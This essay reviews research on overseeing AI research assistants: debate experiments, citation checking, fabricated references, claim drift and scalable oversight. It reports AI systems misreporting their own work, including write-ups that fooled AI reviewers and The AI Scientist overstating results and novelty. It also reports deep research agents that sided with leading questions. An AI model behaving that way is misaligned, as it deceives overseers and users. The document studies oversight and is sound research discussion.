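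The gap in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy should widen as advisers become more persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is a problem for a reader with one research assistant because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

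### What the verified quotations contributed

Verifying quotations stops an adviser from inventing evidence. Khan and colleagues explain that without verification, an adviser could make up an alternative plot, and a judge who had never seen the story couldn't tell. They tested the effect of quotations with GPT-4-Turbo as both adviser and judge. Accuracy was lower when advisers could only argue than when they could both argue and quote. It was well above both levels when they could only quote, which suggests that their arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

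If the same holds for people, an overseer might do better to read the cited passages before the report's account of them. However, the test used only one model as judge, and the researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find extracts hard to follow without them. Model judges also sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions.

Genuine quotations did not protect judges from a consultant who chose them selectively. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants, who advised the judge without an opponent, quoted more in each round than the two human debaters combined. Over a whole session, they revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates, but their judges were still less accurate. In 52% of the consultancy sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a crucial piece of evidence from a dishonest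 consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to supply that evidence. A program can verify that a quotation is genuine, and the judge can decide what it implies, but neither check is likely to reveal a passage that nobody has quoted.

Even an opponent is an imperfect safeguard. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence. The debaters also needed to know only one story, which is far easier than knowing a whole research literature. Khan and colleagues consider it an open question whether their results would extend to scientific debates in which the two sides quote published papers.

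### Where debate gave no gain

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with models as both advisers and judges. Three sets came with a text that only the advisers could read. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science and similar subjects and had no hidden text, so the advisers' advantage was supposed to come from greater ability.

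Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. Compared with judging without help, debate clearly improved accuracy on tasks with a text hidden from the judge, except for the weakest judge. On text-only questions without a hidden source, the gains were small or absent. GPT-3.5 improved as a judge, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and the weakest judge did worse with debate than alone. Judges did best when they could read the hidden text themselves, which suggests that an overseer who can open a source should do so rather than listen to two systems argue about it.

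These results do not isolate the effect of verified quotations. A judge who lacks the text has more to learn from any debate about it, so the advantage could come from the missing information rather than from the verification. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a method that works on quotations will work equally well on reasoning. Citations mainly help when the overseer lacks information that a source contains.

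Assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time also makes consultancy look worse than ordinary use of an AI system. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it preferred. On questions with a hidden text, that answer was correct 88% of the time. Judges were more accurate overall on these questions with a single adviser than with a debate, because they mostly agreed with an adviser who was mostly right. But judges found the adviser equally convincing when it was wrong. Debate made them much better at rejecting its wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones.

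Which method is better therefore depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Someone who wants a quick answer to an everyday question may reasonably prefer the single adviser. An overseer has more reason to prefer debate, because an overseer's main job is to catch the system's mistakes.

Later work tests claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease after a debate or a consultancy, with 448 sessions of each. Debate led to more accurate judgements in both groups. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose about twice as much with consultancy (20.0%) as with debate (9.9%). These results are useful because the judges in the science-fiction experiments had no prior opinions to defend.

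### Citations and trust

Ordinary users of an AI system often have no opponent and no program to verify the quotations in its answers. They see links and decide how much to trust them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant to the answer and others random. Participants reported more trust in answers that had citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust.

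The effect of random citations shows that references can raise trust whatever they contain. The lower trust among people who checked the citations is harder to interpret. They may have lost trust because of what they found, or checked because they were already suspicious. An experiment could separate these explanations by requiring some participants to open the links and preventing others from doing so.

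Good data on how often readers open the links in AI-written reports are hard to find, but occasional checks will often miss uncommon errors. If 10% of a report's citations are bad and a reader checks three at random, the chance of finding a bad one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The reader also has to read each page closely, because most unsupported citations in the tests by Onweller and colleagues still led to a page on the right subject.

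### The fabricated references at NeurIPS 2025

Fabricated references can also get past expert reviewers. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper. Some of the references looked suspicious even without a lookup. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credited a paper to John Smith and Jane Doe.

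The data come from GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for detecting such references and so benefits from publicity about them. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff reviewed each reference that the tool flagged. That review matters because the tool wrongly flagged many real references in the test by Shi and colleagues. Ansari alone classified the entries, using GPTZero's published list and its notes on each one. GPTZero's count of 100 fabrications could be too low if the tool missed some, or too high if its staff misjudged a few.

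Ansari concludes that peer review does not include effective checks of references. The obvious placeholders make that plausible, and Zhao and colleagues found that most invented references in preprints remained in the journal versions. But a list of accepted papers cannot show how many fabrications reviewers caught, because authors may have removed those references or the conference may have rejected the papers. Authors can also revise a paper after acceptance, so they may have added some of the fabricated references after review.

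Ansari also argues that these references escaped notice because each combined several kinds of deception. The evidence for this is weak. Ansari gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category, so the finding that all 100 were "compound" follows from the method. The data also don't cover what reviewers looked at. A simpler explanation is that reviewers rarely look up references, which is reasonable given how long it would take to find a fabrication. If the scanned papers averaged 50 references each, there was about one known fabrication for every 2,400 references. At five minutes per reference, a reviewer checking at random would need about 200 hours to find one.

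### Do checking tools free attention or lend credit?

A program could check all those references with little effort, and the usual hope is that reviewers would then have more time for harder questions, such as whether the evidence is complete. No experiment seems to have measured this directly, but the debate studies offer some indirect support. Judges in those studies could rely on the quotations being real, so they could concentrate on what the passages meant. They reached 84% accuracy after seeing only 3.5% of the story, and their debates were about two-thirds as long as the consultancies.

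However, an automatic citation checker can save time only for people who already check references. If conference reviewers seldom look them up, the tool would catch fabrications that now get through, but it would not give reviewers more time to assess the argument. The people most likely to save time are those who already check carefully, such as editors, librarians and researchers preparing a systematic review. Even they might use the time to read more papers rather than read each one more critically.

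There is stronger evidence that visible signs of support can make people trust an answer as a whole. Random citations raised trust in the chatbot's answers, and in the second study by Recchia and colleagues, online research raised confidence in wrong answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar effect when people checked facts with an AI assistant. On items the assistant got wrong, people were less accurate when it showed its verdict, evidence and reasoning than when they had no help. None of these experiments tested a label such as "all citations verified", but one could easily have the same effect.

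Some increase in trust is justified, and its proper size depends on how often reports with wrong conclusions also have good citations. By Bayes' rule:

odds that the conclusion is right after a pass = odds before × (pass rate when right / pass rate when wrong)

Suppose that a research assistant's conclusions are right 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. Its citations all pass a check in 90% of the reports with a right conclusion and in 80% of those with a wrong one. After a pass, the odds are 3 × 0.9 / 0.8, or about 3.4 to 1, so the reader's confidence should rise from 75% to only 77%. After a failure, the odds are 3 × 0.1 / 0.2, or 1.5 to 1, so confidence should fall to 60%. These numbers are invented, but whenever most reports pass, a failed check should lower confidence more than a pass raises it.

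Researchers could test how citation checks affect people's judgment by giving two groups the same reports, all with sound citations but some with flawed conclusions. Only one group would see a label confirming that the citations had passed. That group should catch more of the flawed conclusions if the label lets people focus on the rest of the report, and fewer if it makes them trust the conclusions too much.

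The way a tool presents its results might reduce the risk. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people relied on the assistant less uncritically when they saw two of its outputs with contrasting verdicts. A citation checker could similarly show the strongest passage against a claim beside the passage that supports it. Another approach is to hold people responsible for understanding what they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question researchers about AI-assisted work, without letting them use AI to answer. The proposal has not yet been tested, but the paper cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

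## Claims that a reference cannot settle

A research assistant could cite only real sources, describe each one correctly and rely on all of them, and still reach a wrong conclusion. The claims that a citation check leaves open arise in three different situations, which call for different responses from an overseer, though people tend to call all of these claims "unverifiable".

### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

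Many claims are unchecked only because the overseer ran out of time or did not know where to look. The evidence exists in a paper, a program or a log. For example, somebody with ten minutes may miss two larger trials of drug X that came out in 2023, but a medical librarian with a day would almost certainly find them.

An experiment or a calculation could settle some claims that no existing document can. For example, it would take another trial to find out whether Smith's 30% reduction would appear again in a thousand new patients. A calculation usually takes less work, since someone with Smith's patient records could recount the relapses in an afternoon.

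Other claims, such as that a finding is important, that an idea is new enough to matter or that one explanation is better than another, have no agreed criteria. The claim that drug X should be first-line treatment is partly of this kind, because two specialists could accept every figure about the drug and still disagree about how much liver damage is acceptable to prevent a relapse. If specialists also share a bias, the claim becomes hard to supervise in Bowkis and colleagues' sense of the term.

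One sentence can raise all of these problems. The claim "Drug X cut relapses by 30%, so it should be first-line treatment" depends on whether other trials exist, what the drug does in new patients and how bad a relapse is compared with the side effects. An overseer who labels it only "unverifiable" will not know whether to pay for a search, a trial or a panel of specialists.

### What a wider search finds

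Evidence from AI research systems suggests that many claims that seem unverifiable could be checked but haven't been. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited four systems that carry out and write up computing research. It looked for claim drift, an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. A system might overstate what the paper that inspired its idea shows, describe one method but run another, or conclude more than its experiments support.

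In one project, a system was supposed to add corrections to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but its first version replaced the model instead. If the write-up had credited the results to added corrections, that claim would have drifted. Changing the plan is not drift if the write-up reports the change.

The auditors first worked within a fixed budget and could not decide on 172 of the 344 records for three of the systems. (A record pairs a claim with one kind of evidence it needs, so a claim can appear more than once.) They then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra search more widely, with web access, and reassess the undecided records. The fourth system, XCIENTIST, is the auditors' own and saves source passages, design changes and test results as it works. The table combines the counts from both stages.

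| Outcome | Three other systems, fixed budget | Three other systems, after wider search | XCIENTIST, fixed budget | XCIENTIST, after wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 158 | 271 | 333 | 355 |
| Drifted | 14 | 48 | 3 | 4 |
| Undecided | 172 | 25 | 26 | 3 |

The wider search resolved 147 of the 172 undecided records, of which 113 were supported and 34 had drifted. The other 25 stayed open. Drift appeared in 23% of the records resolved this way, compared with 8% of those the auditors could decide at first. An overseer who accepted every undecided claim would have missed 34 of the 48 known cases of drift.

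A model produced the new verdicts, and they are not final. Human reviewers examined 20 selected records and changed six labels, all to "supported". For five of the six, they had recovered run records that showed the claim was supported. XCIENTIST's developers also ran the audit themselves, on claims that differed from system to system, so the comparison between systems is less reliable than the finding that more searching resolves most records. A claim can also match its records perfectly and still be false if the experiment was poor.

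A search can't settle a claim if nobody kept the evidence for it. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 AI research systems they assessed had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution logs or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run. Without these, the overseer has to repeat the experiment.

### Wrong and retracted sources

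If a journal retracts Smith 2021 because the relapse counts were invented, the paper still exists, reports a 30% reduction and supports the sentence that cites it. A program can find the retraction by looking up the paper's status, so this problem is fairly easy to catch if someone checks. A wrong paper that nobody has retracted is much harder to catch, because the overseer has to find the error in the paper.

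In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do this. Their benchmark, SPOT, contains 91 errors in 83 papers published from 2024 onwards, and in every case the papers' own authors had acknowledged the mistake. There are 37 faulty equations or proofs, 27 duplicated images and 18 sets of values that disagree between the text, tables and figures. The rest are mostly statistical mistakes and mislabelled materials. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error, so a reader would have had to go through about 16 reports to find one. (That may be slightly harsh on o3, because the scoring treated any error missing from the list as a false alarm.)

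*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the best result since then. The tool divides a paper into sections by theme, gives more computing time to the difficult ones, has separate agents examine each section in depth and then merges their findings. It found 26 of 29 errors (89.7%). In one case, a paper on Banach spaces, a topic in advanced mathematics, a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro had accepted a false claim, but the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

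The increase from 21.1% to 89.7% greatly overstates the progress. Jayaram and colleagues tested only on the proof and equation errors in mathematics and computer science, and their grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. Proofs were already o3's best category. Given four attempts, it found 62.6% of all equation and proof errors in SPOT. The comparison with the single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 16 of the same 29 errors under the same grader, better measures what the tool adds.

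They do not report false alarms for this test. When they offered an earlier version to authors at two computer-science conferences, 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. More than a third of the ICML respondents also said it had found theoretical errors that took over an hour to fix. Only 857 people responded, for more than 4,700 reviewed papers, and those who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply.

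SPOT leaves out errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. A high score therefore shows that a system can find errors that a careful enough reader could find from the paper alone. These include errors in unchecked claims and, in proofs, in some claims that need a calculation. Such a search would show whether Smith's relapse counts produce a 30% reduction, but it probably wouldn't show that the patients never existed or that a real difference of 15 relapses was due to chance.

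### Omitted evidence

A report can also mislead by what it leaves out, such as the two trials that found no benefit from drug X. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this on 168 questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. The questions are leading (one asks why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels). A model labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral, and the answer counted as one-sided unless it had statements both for and against.

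The results below are from August 2025, and the companies have since replaced most of these products. "Citation accuracy" is the share of citations whose source supported the statement.

| Deep research agent | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 80.1% |

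GPT-5's agent had the best citations and the fewest one-sided answers, yet more than half of its answers were one-sided. Five agents are too few to show how closely the two measures are related, but the results do show that an agent can cite sources fairly accurately and still choose very one-sided evidence.

The measure is a rough guide to omission. A report on drug X could pass by mentioning that the drug is expensive, while leaving out both of the trials that matter. Conversely, a one-sided answer is correct when the evidence is one-sided, and an agent that explains why something is true may simply be answering the question it received. Stronger evidence comes from GPT-5's agent, which gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same debate question, agreeing with the question each time. The two answers can't both be fair accounts of the evidence. An overseer could easily test for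 this by asking why drug X should be first-line treatment, then why it should not, and comparing the sources in the two reports.

Omissions are difficult even for systems meant to find faults. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers, and all the AI reviewers struggled with the errors of omission. The researcher did not check all 100 errors by hand, and planted errors may differ from natural ones. The best systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) caught 91% of planted numerical errors, but a wrong number is on the page for a reviewer to question. To notice a missing control group, the reviewer has to know that there should be one.

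Rasheed and colleagues propose that evaluations of research agents should score "contradiction transparency", meaning whether a report shows where its evidence conflicts. Scoring this would discourage agents from downplaying disagreements between papers they have read. An evaluator would still need a separate search to find conflicts with papers the agent never retrieved.

Missing evidence is a problem that hasn't been checked but could be, since anyone can find the trials. Unlike with a retracted source, the overseer can't easily tell when the search is finished. Ten searches that find no contrary trial make it less likely that one exists, but an eleventh could still find one.

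### Inferences that go beyond the sources

The word "so" in the drug X sentence marks an inference that appears in no source. Smith compared drug X only with a placebo, but the conclusion also depends on how it compares with other drugs. A trial of drug X against the current first-line drug could fill part of this gap.

AI-written papers still seem to draw broad conclusions from narrow evidence after most simpler errors have gone. *ScientistCrew* (2026) reports a hand audit of five such papers, in which people checked 618 numbers and found one wrong. A more persistent fault was making claims about a wider class of methods or settings than the study had tested. One abstract stated that mislabelled data lower the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one, logistic regression. On two tasks, papers from a team of agents that checked each other's work had as many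 errors in total as papers from a single agent, although the team produced about ninety times as much output. Four papers are too few to show which system is better, but they give no sign that the extra checking removed the overly broad claims.

Sometimes a paper's conclusion contradicts its results. Rasheed and colleagues describe how The AI Scientist set out to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its method increased both accuracy and computation. In its paper, it still described this as more efficient training and cited the accuracy figures as evidence, all of which could have been correct.

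Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, allows a more systematic comparison. Given a dataset and a research goal, it works for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and running about 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its reports cites either a paper or a piece of code. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports without seeing the cited code or papers. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

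| Kind of statement | What the expert had to decide | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Can I reproduce it with my own analysis of the data? | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Does the scientific literature support it? | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | Is it a reasonable inference if the stated context is true? | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

Interpretations did much worse than the other statements, but there were only 19 of them, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

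The three percentages measure different things. Experts could accept a literature statement if they found support for it anywhere, even outside the paper that Kosmos cited, so the 82.1% is not a rate of good citations. The standard for interpretations was in one way the easiest. Experts had to assume that the context was correct, so a reasonable inference from a faulty analysis could pass. If faults in analyses and inferences were independent, an interpretation that rested on one analysis would be a reasonable inference from a sound analysis only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 = 0.495).

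In another way, the standard for interpretations was stricter. Experts could at first answer "unsure", but if that was because the statement was unclear or incomplete, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. In one case, Kosmos found that the share of certain fats was 31.0% in the brains of cooled mice and 30.0% in those of mice kept warm. It concluded that the change could help to preserve cell membranes in the cold. The expert doubted that so small a difference mattered and pointed out that untreated mice fell in between, but finally said that there was not enough information. The verdict was recorded as "refuted". Some of the eight interpretations that failed may therefore be unproven rather than wrong.

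In other cases, experts can judge an inference firmly without any reference. Kosmos found that two substances rose and fell together only in the cooled mice, and attributed this to temperature. The expert agreed based on the design of the experiment, because researchers had activated the same neurons in the warm mice, which left temperature as the main difference.

A data-analysis statement can also be wrong even when the cited code produces the reported result. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances, but an expert who repeated the analysis found a weak one that was not significant. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. Anyone who followed the citation would presumably have found code that produced the strong correlation, so checking the citation would not have exposed the mistake.

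### Running the code again

A program can do some of this recalculation. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks a paper claim by claim. It looks for related work the paper does not cite, goes through derivations step by step, compares the code with the description of the method, and runs the code where it can. It labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned (if the authors might have an answer) or unverified. A run counts as evidence only if its dataset, measure and model match those in the claim. The system may repair software versions and file paths, but it may not change the experiment.

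One paper described a program that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. FactReview ran it on the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district". The program produced images both times, but it passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the scene. The instruction seemed to have no effect at that stage, so FactReview questioned the claim that users could control the scene with text. A model that assessed the paper in a single call, without running the code, had accepted the claim.

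Such evidence is hard to get. Of 28 papers with code, 14 had at least one experiment that ran to completion, and only eight yielded valid evidence about at least one claim. Missing data or other files affected 11 papers, and faulty software environments affected nine. Papers with a completed experiment cost an average of $14.40 each, so the main obstacle is what authors release rather than the price.

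Across 300 papers, FactReview accepted 6.8% of the claims that human annotators had marked as flawed or questionable. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accepted 15.3% with the same instructions and budget. FactReview also accepted fewer of the good claims, 77.6% compared with 81.7% for Codex. The annotators started from a list of claims that FactReview's software had extracted, which may have favoured FactReview.

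Much of FactReview's advantage came from reading more widely and more critically, and only a minority came from running code. On the 28 papers with code, turning off code execution raised the share of bad claims it accepted from 6.5% to 8.0%. On all 300 papers, turning off the check of experimental design raised that share from 6.8% to 12.7%, and turning off the literature search lowered the share of problems it found by 14.6 percentage points. Wider and more critical reading resolves unchecked claims, but claims that need a calculation or a computer experiment require redoing the derivations or running the code.

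Rerunning Smith's analysis of drug X would show whether the patient records give a 30% reduction, but not whether the trial was biased. If doctors had given the drug to the healthier patients, the code would still return 30%, and only a better trial could reveal the problem.

### Importance, novelty and weight

Suppose several excellent trials have established that, for every 100 patients treated, drug X prevents 15 relapses and causes two cases of liver damage. Leaving aside cost and other treatments, the drug is worth taking if a case of liver damage is less than 7.5 times as bad as a relapse (15/2). Researchers can ask patients how they compare the two harms, but patients will give different answers, and no citation, calculation or trial can settle how the guideline's writer should handle that disagreement.

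A reference also cannot settle how important an error is. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, or more than four per paper. In a separate test, it found 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. People and the checker agreed much less about which mistakes mattered. Of the confirmed mistakes, 100 were classed as more substantive by people, the checker or both, but only 62 by both.

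Most papers contain some mistake, so finding one does not show that the main result is unreliable. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and Gemma 3 27B did so for almost all. An overseer could not use those answers to decide which articles deserved retraction. More capable models would probably report fewer imaginary errors, but someone would still have to judge how serious the real ones were.

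A reference can settle only some claims of novelty. One earlier paper with the same idea is enough to refute such a claim. According to Rasheed and colleagues, The AI Scientist presented micro-batching, a standard technique for training models, as a new contribution, and a competent search would have exposed this. Yet in the survey by Ding and colleagues, only 38% of systems had any reported check of novelty. When an idea resembles earlier work without repeating it, reviewers have to decide how large a difference counts as new, and they often disagree.

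FactReview raises such claims as questions for the authors, and it does not recommend accepting or rejecting a paper. Mitchener and colleagues likewise let human scientists choose which findings are valuable, because no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is "accurate, novel, and significant".

An overseer can still make these judgements easier to examine by separating them from the facts. A report that recommends drug X as first-line treatment could give the number of relapses prevented, the number of cases of liver damage and the comparison with other drugs, and then state its assumption about how bad liver damage is compared with a relapse. Other people could check the first three. A reader who considers liver damage ten times as bad as a relapse would see why the recommendation does not suit them, even if every citation is sound.

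## Whether good behaviour on citations carries over to claims that cannot be checked

Even when a research assistant's citations are perfect, the overseer must still decide how much to trust its recommendation about drug X. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A citation check evaluates an output, but an overseer who trusts the recommendation because the citations are good is evaluating the process. Carlsmith treats this as a problem of generalisation, in which the overseer has to predict how a system that does well where people can check its work will behave where they can't.

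### Skill, honesty and the oversight method

A model's skill, its honesty and the oversight method could each carry over from citations to other claims. A model that learns to match claims with sources might become better at weighing evidence in general. It might also become more willing to mention a trial that contradicts its advice, even when nobody is likely to find out. The oversight method might work on arguments as well as on citations, whatever the model is like.

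Evidence that a model's skill carries over is not evidence that its honesty or the oversight method does. A model that gets better at weighing evidence also gets better at making a weak case look strong, so it could become less honest as it becomes more skilled. An honest model can give bad medical advice because it knows too little medicine. And an oversight method can fail on a new kind of question even if the model hasn't changed. Debate, for example, helped judges answer questions about a text they didn't have, but helped them little with questions of pure reasoning.

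Kosmos did worse on interpretations than on literature statements, which suggests that skill does not always carry over even within one report. Naboulsi's classifier for true and false statements could not pick out fabricated citations. This is weak evidence that honesty about citations may be separate from honesty in general.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes having AI systems review other AI systems' work. The reviews were reasonable in fairly straightforward cases. But some write-ups convinced the reviewer that an AI had accomplished something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that kind of cheating. These are one researcher's observations, but they illustrate how a review method can earn trust on easy cases and then fail on more important ones.

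### Why nobody can simply measure the carry-over

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One plan is to have AI agents do more and more of this research, then combine their results into an estimate of whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work, because producing it involves tasks that are hard to supervise. Human approval is a poor training signal for such tasks, so developers may have to train agents on an easier proxy task and hope that the ability carries over.

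In one example, the target task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks seem closely related, since learning the proxy might teach an agent a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent has only learned to predict the results of bad tests.

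An AI research assistant's score on citations may not show how sound its recommendations are. The proxy task might be to judge whether a source supports a claim, and the target task to judge whether a recommendation follows from the evidence. Suppose two assistants both score 90% on citations, but one gives sound recommendations 80% of the time and the other 50%. Only someone who could judge the recommendations would see the difference.

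In most fields, mistakes of judgement eventually come to light because something built on them fails. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the Institute's alignment team, explains why we may not be able to rely on such failures to make powerful AI safe. The note describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but may kill the patient, while testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict its effects in people. A company can find out whether a vague business decision was good by watching its profits, but the most direct test of whether a very powerful AI system is safe would be to deploy it.

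The recommendation about drug X falls somewhere between these cases. If it is wrong, patients will relapse or suffer side effects. Somebody may notice if hospitals keep good records, but only slowly and after patients have been harmed.

A skill that carries over must also last once people start using the system. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this because developers can keep training a model on data from its actual use. For citations, that works only if somebody keeps checking them. DR Tulu's citations got worse after its developers switched off the citation reward.

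### Judging relevance

An overseer who can't judge a whole recommendation could try to split it into parts. For drug X, it is easy to check whether each trial exists, whether it was randomised and whether its figures add up. Other parts still need judgement. If Smith's patients were in hospital and the reader's patients live at home, someone has to decide how far the trial's results apply to the reader's patients, and neither the paper nor the citation contains the answer.

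Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example from their own field. Researchers often study a "model organism", an AI model deliberately given some flaw. The overseer has to judge how far the results apply to a model that was not deliberately given the flaw. If the overseer misjudges this, every conclusion that relies on the experiment is in doubt, even if the experiment is cited accurately.

Splitting the task is still worthwhile if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how often that is true of research. They point out that most existing oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on every part. That assumption is reasonable when someone is checking whether a paper contains a number, but much less so when they are judging whether a trial in one group of patients applies to another.

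### Ten findings and one shared assumption

The overseer also has to combine the parts into a judgement about the whole. This is easy in a proof, because the conclusion is true if every step is correct. Evidence about a treatment only makes a conclusion more or less probable, and its combined weight depends on how much the pieces overlap.

Suppose ten studies report that drug X prevents relapses, and each finding would by itself double the odds that the drug works. If the findings are independent, even odds become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If all ten depend on one shared assumption so completely that the first result determines the other nine, the odds become 2 to 1. A report could cite and describe all ten studies correctly in either case.

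Real studies rarely overlap that completely, but even a small chance of a shared fault can destroy most of the evidence. Suppose that all ten studies used the same questionnaire to count relapses. If the questionnaire is good, each study has an 80% chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. If the questionnaire is faulty, every study is positive whether the drug works or not. Let f be the chance that it is faulty, and suppose that this has nothing to do with whether the drug works. After ten positive results, starting from even odds:

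odds that the drug works = (f + (1 − f) × 0.8¹⁰) / (f + (1 − f) × 0.4¹⁰)

| Chance that the questionnaire is faulty | Odds that the drug works | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 11.5 to 1 | 92% |
| 10% | 2.0 to 1 | 66% |

A 1% chance of a shared fault reduces the odds almost a hundredfold. More studies of the same kind don't help. With a 10% chance of a fault, twenty positive results out of twenty would leave the odds at only 1.1 to 1, because a perfect run is a sign that the questionnaire is faulty.

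Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of this overlap than human research. Copies of one model share their parameters and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers also share biases, and research papers share methods and assumptions. AI agents can also produce many more papers, which gives an overseer more evidence to combine but also more places where a shared fault could go unnoticed.

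Citations can reveal some of the overlap. If all ten studies cite the same paper for their questionnaire, a program could detect this. But an assumption everybody takes for granted may have no citation. Comparing studies in pairs can also miss an overlap. For example, if you toss two fair coins and record the first result, the second result and whether they match, any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

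An overseer could avoid some of the difficulty by relying on a few key studies, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams from safety engineering that show which pieces of evidence depend on which others. They also suggest having an agent design a few new studies that capture what a large collection has found. A second agent would test these studies by trying to predict the collection's conclusions from them alone. People would then have less to read and fewer overlaps to account for.

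### Why some researchers expect carry-over

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI models' skills to carry over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), he compares today's reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of text, and it did not generalise well to other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to do tasks it had not been specifically trained for. As developers extend reinforcement learning from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks, Amodei expects it to generalise in the same way.

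Patel objected that so much emphasis on checkable tasks suggests a lack of faith in generalisation. Amodei replied that models already generalise substantially from verifiable tasks to others. He was still unsure about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. In the bad outcome he described, models master everything checkable and many of those skills carry over to other tasks, but not enough to cover all of them.

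Bowkis and colleagues respond that training on human ratings explains models' writing ability better than carry-over from mathematics does. Good writing has no clear criteria, but people can usually recognise it, so developers can train models on human ratings of it. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out carry-over. To test for that, researchers would have to compare a model trained only on checkable tasks with one also trained on ratings. Amodei's argument is also mainly about skill, and a model could become excellent at research without becoming any more candid about evidence that contradicts its conclusions.

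Another reason for optimism is that people may not need to solve the hardest version of the problem themselves. Jan Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people only need to build a model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they can trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then work on aligning more capable ones, and human researchers could still understand its work because it would be in their own field. Leike also points out that several areas of alignment research already have usable measures of progress, and that models are doing a growing share of the practical work.

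Leike acknowledges a gap in this plan. Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. The best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit much from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning had little to improve. To work around poor research judgement, Leike suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the results and replicating the most interesting ones many times. But repetition would not remove an error that every copy of the model makes.

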